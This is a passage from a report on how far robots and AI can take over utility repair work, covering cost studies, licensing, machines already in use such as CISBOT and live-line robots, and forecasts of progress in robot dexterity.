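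Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, developed a theory of this effect for AI in general. They model work as a fixed sequence of steps. AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row, which they call a chain, and a person checks only the final result. If the check takes time *t* and the AI succeeds at each step with probability *q*, repeating the chain until it works takes an average of

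$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n}$$

In one of their examples, whether AI saves time depends on the order of the steps. The job has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes a person 8 minutes, while the AI succeeds at it 70% of the time and its work takes 6 minutes to check. A hard step takes a person 6 minutes, while the AI succeeds 30% of the time and its work takes 3.5 minutes to check. An easy step by itself takes an average of 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes with AI, which is slower than doing it by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, one check covers both, and they take an average of 6/0.49 = 12.2 minutes with AI instead of 16 by hand.

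The evidence for this is mixed, and all of it is correlational. Demirer and colleagues found that steps done by AI cluster more than they would by chance. In 525 business processes whose order practitioners had documented, firms used AI for a smaller share of the steps when the steps suited to AI were more scattered. The same test on O*NET occupations showed no clear relationship, but O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the test relied on an AI model's guess.

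None of the data is about repair crews, so applying the theory to them is an inference. Travel should make the effect stronger, because whoever checks the work may have to drive to it. Checking by video would avoid the trip for steps that a camera can show. In the model, a failed attempt wastes only the checker's time, but some repair errors can't be undone, so long unsupervised chains of steps are riskier in repair.

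If the theory carries over, better robots may save little on a given kind of repair for years and then a lot at once, when the last step that needs a crew is automated. Smaller savings can come earlier from shrinking the crew. A machine that let five people do the work of six at a burst main would save about a sixth of the labour on every visit, even though the crew would still have to drive there.

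### What happened when economists added up the costs

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed estimate of the gap between what AI can do and what is worth paying for. It identified 414 tasks in American businesses, such as checking products for defects, that computer vision (software that interprets images) could take over. The researchers asked people who knew the tasks how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building such a system and running it for five years, and compared that cost with the pay of the workers who do the task.

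The study's example of a bad investment is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of their time, so a camera that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. The study's standard system costs $1,765,000 to develop and $243,000 a year to maintain.

Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay in the businesses studied, and only 23% of that pay was for tasks worth automating. With free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team, the share rose to 49%. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports the same 23%, along with an estimate that 80% of vision tasks are technically feasible to automate. It attributes the difference to the cost of adapting a system to each business.

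Sharing a system between firms made more difference than making it cheaper to engineer. If one system could do a task for every business in the country, it would be worth automating work that accounts for 88% of the pay. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, because firms are slow to join shared platforms and reluctant to hand over their data.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, allowed for partial as well as full automation. It found that firms acting alone would automate work worth 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, 8.4 points of it through partial automation. If firms shared systems within narrowly defined industries, the total would rise to 96.7%. The 10.8% is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 23%, because it counts only the part of each task that AI takes over,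 while the 23% counts whole tasks.

Partial automation is so common in these results because each further gain in accuracy costs more. For a simple yes-or-no judgement, a small system replaced 80% of the labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large replaced 91%. The owner of a repair robot would face a similar choice. In the example with $5,000 of damage, raising the success rate from 80% to 95% is worth $1,050 per attempt, but raising it from 95% to 99% is worth only $280 more. It may be cheaper to send the robot to easy jobs and leave the rest to the crew than to keep improving the robot.

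Both studies assume that a developer has to train a system for each task. General-purpose models now do many visual tasks without such training, so costs have probably fallen since. For repair, it matters more that software is easy to copy. Every water company could use the same model, but a robot can be in only one street at a time, and each new robot costs nearly as much as the last. This may be why the gap between the work a system can do and the work it can do at a competitive cost is so much wider for robots. Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive for less than a hundredth of the work they can do.

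### Licences, safety codes and liability

Rules can keep a robot out of work that it could do cheaply, but most of them regulate the result or require somebody to be responsible for it. The main ones for repair in the US are these:

| Rule | What it requires | Does it bar a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| State and local licences for electricians and plumbers | A licensed person does or supervises the work | It can bar a robot working alone |
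| Workplace rules on live electrical parts | Only trained, "qualified" people work on them | A qualified person can use a machine as a tool, but a robot working alone is a grey area |
| Electrical and plumbing codes | Safe materials, wiring and joints | No, if the work passes inspection |
| Drinking-water rules | Safe water, approved materials, a certified operator in charge | No, but a person must be in charge |
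| Trench-safety rules | A competent person inspects the trench, and workers in it have protection from collapse | No |

Licences are the biggest obstacle. Most states license electricians and plumbers, typically after an exam and several years of supervised work, and a robot can't hold a licence. Apprentices can usually work under a licensed person, and a state could let robots work on the same terms or treat them as tools. The cost of a repair would then depend largely on where the supervisor has to be. An electrician who can watch four robots from an office adds little to the cost of each job, but one who has to stand beside the robot all day costs about as much as an electrician doing the repair.

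These licences matter more in buildings than on public networks. Utilities generally train their own line workers, who don't usually need an electrician's licence to repair the company's lines. The rules also vary by country. Britain has no general licence for plumbers, although anyone paid to work on gas appliances must be registered.

Most code requirements are the same whoever does the work. The National Electrical Code, which states and cities adopt in some form, specifies things like wire size and the protection around the wire. Limits on lead in plumbing also apply no matter who installs the pipe. An inspector can check a robot's wiring against the same code as a person's, as long as the wall is still open.

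Liability makes a robot's failures more expensive, though it doesn't bar contractors from using one either. A contractor whose robot floods a house should expect a claim from the owner, just as if an employee had caused the flood. If the robot was defective, the contractor may try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Until courts and insurers have seen many such cases, contractors can't be sure who will end up paying, and insurers have little data for setting premiums.

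Rare disasters can matter more than ordinary failures. If one attempt in 10,000 hits a gas pipe and causes $5 million of damage, that adds an average of $500 to the cost of each attempt. The limit at 95% success would fall from $1,650 to $1,150. Crews also hit gas pipes, so only the robot's extra risk should count against it. But an operator would need tens of thousands of attempts to show that its robot was no worse than a crew.

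### When an expensive robot is worth it

Danger to workers is a good reason to pay more for a robot. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. If a night-time repair on a storm-damaged line carried a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a worker, avoiding that risk would be worth $650 per visit. Adding this to the crew's $2,000 raises the limit for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time from $600 to $1,120. An employer might not count the full $650, because its insurance and wage costs reflect only part of the risk.

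A robot can also make some safety work unnecessary. US trench rules protect employees, so if only the robot goes into the hole, the crew may not need to shore it unless the street or a nearby building needs support. Skipping shoring would remove one of the slower steps in repairing a main.

A shortage of workers can make a robot worth more, because the alternative may be no repair for several days. Suppose a leak does $700 of damage a day and the next free crew is three days away. Waiting for the crew then costs $4,100 in total. A robot that is available immediately and succeeds 80% of the time would be worth using at up to $2,280, nearly four times the original limit. This advantage lasts only as long as the shortage, so a company that buys a robot for five years has to expect the shortage to continue.

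A robot can work at night, when many pipes burst and crews charge overtime. But working around the clock saves money only by spreading the robot's fixed annual cost over more jobs. In the earlier example, doubling the jobs from 250 to 500 a year lowers the cost per attempt only from $820 to $660, because each job still needs $500 of transport, set-up and supervision. That is still too expensive for a robot that fails one time in five, unless a crew's night rate is higher than $2,000. If the night rate is $3,000, the robot is cheaper as long as each attempt costs less than $1,400.

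## Which parts of maintenance have machines already taken over?

Machines now do much of the power line inspection, and in some places they seal leaking gas pipes, connect live wires or dig. Most repair machines still need a person to steer or supervise them. Utilities have also eliminated some tasks without robots, by changing the equipment.

### Inspection

In the Chinese province of Hunan, drones patrol every power line of 35 kilovolts or more, flying pre-set routes without a pilot. 湖南日报 (2026), the provincial newspaper, reports that they are more than five times as efficient as human patrols. In the province's 500-kilovolt substations, robots, cameras and fixed sensors monitor the equipment, software makes a first diagnosis, and staff in a control room receive the abnormal cases. The staff can also operate switches from there, but somebody still has to go to the site to replace a broken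 part.

State Grid, China's largest power company, has other inspection machines that work by themselves. *高寒电网“黑科技”亮相世界人工智能大会* (董, 2026) describes one that uses sound to detect electrical discharges in switchgear, the cabinets that hold switches and circuit breakers. It plans its own route, avoids obstacles and classifies the discharges it finds. The company says it costs 70% less than manual inspection.

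Legged robots can reach places that wheeled robots can't. State Grid used robotic dogs to patrol power facilities in Tianjin around the clock, according to China Daily's *Green energy powers 2026 World Intelligence Expo*, and Xinhua's *Tight spaces?* (2026) shows a six-legged robot for flooded or narrow underground corridors. Both sources are short promotional items with no figures on how many faults the robots found or missed.

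Some machines travel along the power line. People's Daily Online's *Snake-like robot crawls along power lines to inspect safety* (2026) describes one in Kunming that crawls past obstacles on its own and examines the line with cameras and thermal imagers. A newer robot, finished in October 2026, tests insulators, the porcelain discs that keep the current from reaching the pylon. *输电线路零值绝缘子智能化诊断机器人制成* (华, 2026) reports that it checks a string of 35 discs in six minutes, with the power on and nobody climbing the pylon, and identifies faulty ones with over 95% accuracy.

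An accuracy of 95% is less impressive if faults are rare. Suppose one disc in 500 is faulty, and the robot correctly classifies 95% of good discs and 95% of faulty ones. Among 35,000 discs, it would find about 67 of the 70 faulty ones but also flag about 1,750 good ones. Somebody would have to retest the flagged discs, though that is far less work than testing all 35,000.

Sewer inspectors have used machines for decades. They send a wheeled camera through the pipe on a cable, so nobody has to go inside. A worker in a van still steers the camera and records the cracks and blockages, although software can now label many of them.

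Leak sensors go further, because they stay on the pipe and listen for the sound of escaping water. If two sensors are a distance *D* apart and the leak is between them, the sound reaches the nearer one first. The distance from that sensor to the leak is

$$x = \frac{D - v\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where *v* is the speed of sound along the pipe and *Δt* is the delay before the sound reaches the other sensor. With sensors 200 metres apart, a speed of 1,200 metres per second and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the leak is 70 metres from the nearer sensor. But sound travels much more slowly along plastic than along iron. If the map wrongly lists a plastic pipe as iron and the true speed is 400 metres per second, the leak is actually at 90 metres, and the crew digs 20 metres away from it. Sensors can thus replace much of the search for a leak, but they depend on the same records that mislead crews.

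### Repairing gas mains from inside

The best-documented repair machine is CISBOT, the Cast Iron Joint Sealing Robot, made by ULC Technologies. Old cast-iron gas mains consist of short pipes, and the joints between them leak as their packing ages. CISBOT crawls through the main while gas is still flowing, drills into each joint and injects a sealant.

CISBOT is a remote-controlled tool, despite its name, and people do all the work of getting it into the pipe. Con Edison's presentation *CISBOT* (2017) describes how the New York utility digs a seven-foot hole and installs an entry fitting, after which ULC operates the machine. In London, the operators steered it remotely from a vehicle above ground, according to Robotics and Innovation's *Cadent deploys robots for London gas main work*.

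The robot still saves a lot of digging. In the London project, the gas network Cadent repaired 1,300 joints along 5 kilometres of main from 20 holes. Cadent says this took seven months instead of three years. ENR's *Joint filling robot is game changer for gas utilities*, from about 2018, puts the cost at a quarter of that of sealing the joints by hand and a tenth of that of replacing the pipe. Those figures come from an interested party, but the small number of holes alone makes a large saving plausible.

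CISBOT also avoids the problem that most repair robots do too few jobs per year to be economical. ENR put the cost of a unit, including its truck, at about $1 million. If a unit lasted ten years and completed one project like London's every year, the equipment would cost about $77 per joint. A robot that needed a new hole for every joint could not seal as many in a year.

However, CISBOT has done only a modest amount of work. The Construction Index's *Gas pipe robot reaches repairs landmark* reports 50,000 joints repaired over 14 years, along 183 kilometres of main, 120 of them in the UK. By July 2024 the total had passed 130 miles (about 210 kilometres), according to Utility Dive's *ULC Technologies expands CISBOT robotic gas main repair technology* (2024). Perhaps 40 to 60 of those miles were in the US, which has 1.2 million miles of gas mains. Materials Performance's *U.S. DOE Provides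 $33 Million for Natural Gas Pipeline Projects* (2020) reports that about 3% of the country's distribution pipes are old, leak-prone types. If the same share holds for mains, that is about 36,000 miles, and CISBOT has treated less than 0.2% of it.

CISBOT also depends on the joints being alike. *Utility uses robotic technology for pipeline maintenance* reports that Spire, a gas utility in Missouri, was satisfied with the machine in its second year of use but found that some joints had been sealed on the inside as well as the outside, which limited where the machine could drill. Nobody had known about the inside seals when choosing the pipes.

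A more ambitious idea is to build a new pipe inside the old one. The US government's REPAIR programme, which began in 2020, funds robots that line gas mains from within, as well as tools for inspecting and mapping the mains. The lining must last at least 50 years and keep working even if the old pipe around it rusts away. According to the Department of Energy, digging up and replacing pipes costs up to $10 million per mile, and it wants the new methods to be 10 to 20 times cheaper.

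The programme has produced prototypes and field tests. Spice (2024) reported that a Carnegie Mellon University project to inspect and repair pipes by robot was nearing completion after three years. General Electric's research arm has arranged field tests of a system called PLUTO, which it projects will cost as little as $200,000 to $500,000 per mile, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GE demonstrates robot that inspects restores natural gas pipelines*. *Fueling the Future*, a technical paper on PLUTO, describes the system as still being developed for commercial service and mentions water and sewer pipes as a possible later use.

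### Working on live wires

Power companies often want to repair or extend a line without cutting off anyone's electricity, so somebody has to work within reach of a live wire. In China, machines have begun to do some of this work.

In China's northern province of Heilongjiang, two-armed machines connect branch wires to live 10-kilovolt lines, trim trees and replace surge arresters, which protect equipment from lightning (快科技, *不惧10千伏高压 国家电网双臂机器人实现带电接引*, 2026). A worker directs each machine from the ground with a tablet, while cameras and force sensors guide its finer movements. Nine of the province's power supply units have such machines.

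People also prepare the work. *视频｜太高效了！智能机器人8分钟完成电力作业* (李, 2026) reports that at a job in Beijing in June 2026, workers handed the wire to a machine, which connected it in eight minutes. That time doesn't include the rest of the visit, such as assembling the machine, which two people can do in five minutes.

At least one of these jobs was an urgent repair. In August 2025 the power company in Zhenjiang sent a machine at five in the morning to replace a damaged insulator, and it finished in 20 minutes. China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025) describes the machine as able to find the wires and plan its movements by itself, which makes it more autonomous than CISBOT. This repair is the clearest evidence that a machine can do hands-on repair outdoors.

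People almost certainly still do most live-line work in China. Gasgoo's *YIJIAHE, Huawei Cloud Launch Z200Pro Live-Line Distribution Network Robot* (2026) reports the maker YIJIAHE's claim that its earlier models work in 19 Chinese provinces and municipalities and have completed more than 80,000 tasks in six years. This averages about 13,000 tasks a year, or 700 per province, while Hunan alone does about 90,000 live-line jobs a year by all methods. The comparison is rough, because YIJIAHE has competitors and its recent years were probably busier than its first. The machines are also still reaching new places, and China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) reports one local company's first use of such a machine in January 2026.

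YIJIAHE's new model, launched in September 2026, finds connection points and plans its own movements. In the company's tests, it completed tasks in under 30 minutes, a 30% gain in efficiency. Automation is less advanced on higher-voltage lines. A machine designed to remove ice from 500-kilovolt lines passed its first trial on a live line on 2 December 2026, according to *湖南造“除冰机器人”试验成功* (刘, 2026). It crossed the spacers that hold the wires apart, but it only simulated removing the ice.

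In Japan's best-known example, West Japan Railway has used a humanoid machine called ZIZAI on its overhead equipment since July 2024. The machine sits on the end of a boom, and an operator in the rail vehicle below steers its arms. West Japan Railway's *新たな多機能鉄道重機２機種を営業線へ導入* (2026) announced two new models: a single arm, in use from October, that can hold 120 kilograms while people work beside it, and a lighter humanoid, in use from November, that cuts trees along the track. The company aims to need about 30% fewer workers but has not reported achieving this.

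### Digging

Automation may have advanced fastest in excavation in 2026. Bedrock Robotics, founded by former Waymo engineers, adds sensors and a computer to ordinary excavators. Some of these have done paid work with nobody at the controls since mid-August, according to Dina's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (2026). A site manager sets the plan and the system determines how to carry it out, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). This is difficult partly because each scoop changes the ground the machine must work on next.

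One of the first sites was a water treatment project in Nevada, but the work was construction, not repair. Moving earth across an open site is much easier than digging beside a gas pipe in a street. Haydon, one of Bedrock's customers, still only plans to test trench work. Driverless digging is a commercial service for new building sites, but there is little evidence of its use to repair burst mains. Builders' use of robots in general more than doubled in 2026, according to a survey covered by Contractor (2026).

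The table shows how much each of these machines still depends on people.

| Machine | Who controls it | Status in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunan's power-line drones | The drone, on a pre-set route | All lines of 35 kilovolts or more | Deal with the faults it finds |
| Sewer cameras | A worker in a van | Routine for decades | Steer, check the pictures |
| CISBOT | Operators in a vehicle | Commercial service since 2009 | Dig, fit the entry tube, steer |
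| REPAIR's pipe-lining robots | Varies by project | Prototypes and field tests | Most pipe replacement |
| Chinese live-line machines | Shared between worker and machine | Regular use in many provinces | Set up, hand over wires, supervise |
| ZIZAI | An operator in the vehicle | In use since 2024, new models this autumn | Steer, work alongside it |
| Bedrock's excavators | The machine, following a manager's plan | Paid construction work since August | Plan the dig, do the other site work |

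### Removing the task

Utilities automated meter reading by replacing the meters, rather than by building robots to read the old ones. Smart meters send their readings by radio or over a network, so nobody has to visit. By 2022 they made up about 72% of American electricity meters, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The number of meter readers in the US fell from about 45,000 in 2008 to roughly 20,000 in 2023, and few other utility jobs have shrunk so much. Some of that fall came from simpler meters that workers could read from a passing car, and installing the new meters created work for a while.

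Automatic switches now handle part of the response to a power cut. Suppose a line serves 1,200 homes in four sections of 300, and its far end can connect to a neighbouring line. A tree falls on the second section, and all 1,200 homes lose power. The switches on either side of the damaged section open and isolate it. The first section gets its power back from the original supply and the last two from the neighbouring line, often within a minute or so. Only the 300 homes on the damaged section have to wait for a crew.

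In a 2014 study of five utilities that used such systems, the US Department of Energy found that, in the best cases, they reduced the number of customers affected by a fault by 45% and the total time customers spent without power by 51%. After a storm in July 2012, the utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, estimated that its switches had let it finish restoring power up to 17 hours sooner and saved it about $1.4 million. Crews still have to remove the fallen trees and splice the wires, but they know which section to search.

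Liners let utilities renew a pipe without digging it up. A crew pulls or pushes a resin-soaked tube into an old sewer, inflates it against the walls and hardens it with heat or ultraviolet light. A worker then steers a small cutter through the sewer to reopen the side connections. The method dates from 1971 and is now routine. The US Environmental Protection Agency examined liners in Denver and Columbus that had been in use for up to 25 years and found no reason to doubt that they would last the intended 50. A liner can prevent decades of repairs in one visit, although it can't help much if the old pipe has already collapsed.

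A utility tunnel makes repairs easier but does not prevent them. Pipes and cables run along the walls of a walkable tunnel, so a crew can see a leak and reach it without closing the road or shoring a trench. Building one applies Simon's idea of environmental control to a street. The level floor, fixed lighting and easily checked map also make the tunnel suitable for inspection robots. There are few good measurements of how much repair work these tunnels save.

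The main drawback of utility tunnels is the cost of building them under streets already full of pipes. Prague has about 90 kilometres of them, built over decades. China had completed about 4,000 kilometres by mid-2022, mostly alongside new roads and districts, but that is a tiny fraction of the length of its buried networks.

### How quickly a network can change

Better designs mostly arrive when a utility replaces something, so they spread slowly. If a utility replaces a share *r* of its pipes each year and never replaces the same pipe twice, the new share after *t* years is

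$$S_t = r \times t$$

A water utility that replaces 1% of its pipes a year, and none of them twice, renews a fifth of its network in 20 years. The 2018 edition of Utah State University's survey of water utilities put the actual rate lower, at 0.8% a year, which would renew 16% of the network in 20 years and all of it in 125.

But 16% of the pipes can account for much more than 16% of the repairs, because cast iron breaks about ten times as often as PVC. Suppose utilities spent the next 20 years replacing only cast iron, always with PVC, and every other pipe kept its current break rate. With the rates from Barfuss's survey, the overall figure would fall from 11.1 breaks a year per 100 miles to

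$$11.1 - 0.16 \times (28.6 - 2.9) \approx 7.0$$

or by 37%. The true fall would be smaller, because the other pipes are getting older too. Even on these generous assumptions, crews would still have to repair about 163,000 breaks a year. They would also have to lay nearly 19,000 miles of new pipe every year, which is itself manual work.

Governments can speed up replacement. Because of the danger of explosions, Britain's safety regulator began a 30-year programme in 2002 to take iron gas mains near buildings out of use, which requires replacing more than 3% of them a year on average. A leaking water main is rarely as dangerous, so water companies face less pressure to pay for replacement at that rate.

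### What the successful cases share

In most of these cases, the network guides the machine. CISBOT can only go forwards or backwards along a pipe, and a line-crawling robot follows a wire. Neither has to find its way across a cluttered site, and each meets roughly the same parts repeatedly. Thibault (2026) similarly reports in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small machines doing repetitive tasks have had the most success in construction, although larger ones such as Bedrock's are starting to change that.

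Each set-up also covers many repairs or inspections. CISBOT seals dozens of joints from each hole, and a drone inspects many pylons per flight. With a burst water main, even if a machine made the repair perfectly, a crew would usually have to bring it, dig a hole and fill it in again for a single repair. Planned work is therefore a better prospect for automation than emergencies. A utility can choose a kilometre of similar pipe, send a machine through it and seal the weak joints before they fail.

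Live-line work is different because each job may need only one connection or one new part. The machine is worth its set-up time mainly because it keeps a person away from a deadly voltage. It also works in the open, on fittings that the power company chose and installed. The insulator in Zhenjiang needed an urgent repair, but it was a standard part in plain view.

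## How far could robots get in ten or twenty years?

Anthropic estimates that each year since 1977, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't already do. At that pace, they will be able to do 18% of the work they can't do now by 2036, and a third of it by 2046. Some researchers expect much faster progress, because general AI models can now control robots and may soon do much of the robotics research. Others expect robots' hands to stay far clumsier than people's until at least the mid-2030s. The two groups disagree mainly about how much data robots need, whether they need a sense of touch, and how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a service.

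### How the answer depends on the rate

If robots gain a constant share *g* of the remaining tasks each year, the part of today's remainder they have gained after *t* years is

$$G_t = 1 - (1-g)^t$$

| Yearly rate | Gained in 10 years | Gained in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the past pace) | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The rate could also change. If it stayed at 2% for five years and then jumped to 10%, robots would gain 47% of the remainder in ten years and 81% in twenty. If the jump came after ten years, the figures would be 18% and 72%. The timing of the jump therefore greatly affects the outlook for 2036, but for 2046 it matters less than whether progress speeds up at all.

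Repair work on a real street would probably lag behind these figures, which count success in any setting.

### Why progress could be fast

Many optimists expect robotics to advance the way language AI did. Developers train a robot foundation model on broad data, then usually adapt it to particular tasks. According to The Robot Report, Tesla's Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang believe that an approach like the one behind large language models will let humanoids perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

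Robots improve in a fairly regular way with more data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations and varied the number of places and objects in them. Success in unfamiliar places roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in variety cut the remaining errors by a similar proportion. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two simple tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time in new places.

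Under a power law, later improvements require far more training than early ones. Suppose training in ten times as many places halves a robot's failures (an invented figure). Cutting failures from 20% to 1% takes a little over four halvings, so developers would need about 20,000 times as many places. General-purpose models may avoid this problem, because they can control unfamiliar robots without extra training.

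The machines are also getting cheaper and more numerous. Robots in Life's *Market Intelligence*, a website's compilation of company and press figures, puts worldwide shipments of humanoids at more than 13,000 in 2025, five times the previous year's. It lists a home robot from the company 1X at $20,000, or $499 a month, and a planned Hyundai factory that would make 30,000 robots a year. It also says that in 2024 Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for humanoid sales, citing a 40% fall in costs. Anthropic found that costs for robots in general fall by 3% a year, a rate at which a 40% fall would take 17 years.

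These figures are second-hand, and a shipped robot isn't necessarily useful. The roboticist Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, notes that companies planning to put humanoids in homes all intend to have a person steer them remotely. He also quotes several founders of humanoid companies who think the technology isn't ready.

Some firms have begun to train robots on recordings of people at work. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that a company called HUMXN extended the idea to the trades in October 2026. HUMXN pays for a household's plumbing, electrical work, heating and air-conditioning repairs, and some cleaning if the household lets in a worker who wears recording equipment.

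Such recordings could ease the shortage of data on unusual faults. A free service should also attract a wide variety of homes, and variety helped most in Lin and colleagues' experiments. But HUMXN has only just started, and nobody has yet shown that a robot trained on such recordings can fix a tap.

AI could also speed up robotics research, much of which consists of writing code and running simulations. AI agents can already do some of this work. People who build AI have high expectations for its use in research. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they also have a stake in its success.

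Physical tests limit how much this can help. Suppose half the time in a robotics project goes on work at a computer and half on tests with real machines. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only

$$\frac{1}{0.5/10 + 0.5} \approx 1.8$$

To gain more, researchers would have to run many robots at once or replace real tests with better simulations.

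### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describe how AI could cause physical production to grow far faster than it ever has. They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. People still do the physical work, but AI plans it and tells them how to do each step. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
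2. Robots replace the workers. Robot-run factories then build more robots and more factories, and the whole system could double in about a year.
3. Very small machines build things at a tiny scale, and could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

The argument assumes that AI can do all the mental work in the economy, including engineering and management, and that robots can do the physical work with roughly today's technology. It also assumes that owners will put most of the output into further growth and that governments will let them.

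AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* supports the yearly doubling with a calculation from the US government's input–output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The tables can be used to estimate how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to produce more of them. If labour is no longer scarce, the time an economy needs to double depends on how long it takes to reproduce its equipment.

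Laws and scarce materials could slow growth. In an interview published by Forethought, the research organisation behind Davidson and Hadshar's work, the guest argues that output would double about yearly even under heavy regulation, that a country which held back would fall behind its competitors, and that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but doesn't consider high confidence justified, partly because nobody knows how much regulation and physical bottlenecks would slow it.

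The weakest assumption is probably that robots will be relatively straightforward to build once AI can do mental work. AI Frontiers assumes this, but roboticists have tried to build a capable hand for decades. Robots could also become common in factories designed for them and still be unable to mend an old water main. Infrastructure owners might then repair less. The Forethought interview suggests that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. If pipes and robot diggers were cheap enough, a city could replace a street's mains at the first leak.

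### Is there enough robot data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks general-purpose robots will come, but not soon, because they lack enough training data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train large models. Robots need data that combines video with the exact movements of their motors, and in August 2025 the largest such collection held about one year's worth. It took just under a year to collect, so at that rate, matching the data used for large models would take about 100,000 years.

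The shortage of robot training data is most severe for manipulation and dexterity, according to Goldberg and Euchner (2026) in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*. Goldberg doubts that two cheaper sources, simulation and online video, can fill the gap. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but small errors in friction or in how a material bends can ruin a grasp, and a difference of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images.

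The figure of 100,000 years describes the size of the gap better than the time needed to close it, because companies can collect data faster each year. If they collected one year's worth in the first year and doubled the amount every year after that, they would reach 100,000 years' worth after *n* years, where

$$2^n - 1 = 100{,}000, \qquad n \approx 17$$

Data collection has grown faster than that. In November 2025, the company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

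Recordings of tradespeople could add much more. The four main American repair occupations have about 3.1 million workers. If 1% of them each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would produce about 7,000 years of recordings annually. Goldberg's objection to video would partly apply, since a camera on a plumber's head doesn't record motor commands or how hard the plumber pushes. Sensors on the hands could capture some of what the camera misses.

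Robots may also need less data than language models did. A model that has learned from text what a valve is and which way it usually turns doesn't have to learn this again from robot data. The progress of general-purpose models since Goldberg wrote is good evidence for this view. However, their failures at inserting plugs are consistent with Goldberg's point that contact between objects is the hard part.

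Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers would combine AI with older methods based on geometry and physics to make a robot reliable at one job, and the robot would then collect data while earning money. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data this way in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this strategy, but the data is real. However, it lacks variety because it comes only from sorting packages, and it includes no examples of infrastructure such as corroded pipes.

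### Do robots need touch?

Brooks, who led robotics research at MIT and whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, thinks most firms are collecting the wrong data. His main example in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) is an experiment from Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled, and took four times as long, although she could still see everything and feel the forces in her muscles.

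A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. No robot hand has nearly that many. Brooks adds that engineers have never made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, so most robots still use two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

Musk and others argue that large amounts of data solved speech, images and language, so more data should solve dexterity too. Brooks replies that engineers in all three fields first had a good way to capture the signal. Speech software, for instance, relies on methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve the parts of a voice that make it intelligible. Nobody has developed an equivalent for recording, storing and replaying touch. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

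One reader raised a good objection to the essay, citing a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag and pick out the right object unseen. A plumber relies on touch in much the same way when feeling for a nut behind a basin.

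Another reader suggested robots could use other signals, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks didn't dispute this, and said the argument was against relying on ordinary cameras alone. A robot with cheap force sensors and ultrasound would be consistent with both positions, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

A third reader recalled that sceptics once thought no machine could master language without experiencing the things words refer to. LLMs proved them wrong, and vision might similarly be enough for dexterity. Physical Intelligence's success with keys and peanut butter supports this, but only for tasks where the robot can see what it is handling. Taking a match out of a box would be a stronger test of Brooks's claim.

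Brooks formally predicted in March 2025 that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In the January 2026 scorecard, Brooks added that it may still "improve markedly" by then. Even if Brooks is right, robots could take over a good part of repair, because a robot could be far less dexterous than a human hand and still tighten most clamps.

### How long driverless cars took

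In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. The idea began to look practical to a wider public only in 2007, when driverless cars competed on simulated city streets in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2020 Waymo opened a paid driverless service to the public in Phoenix, 33 years after the talk and 13 after the contest. Brooks reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's traffic.

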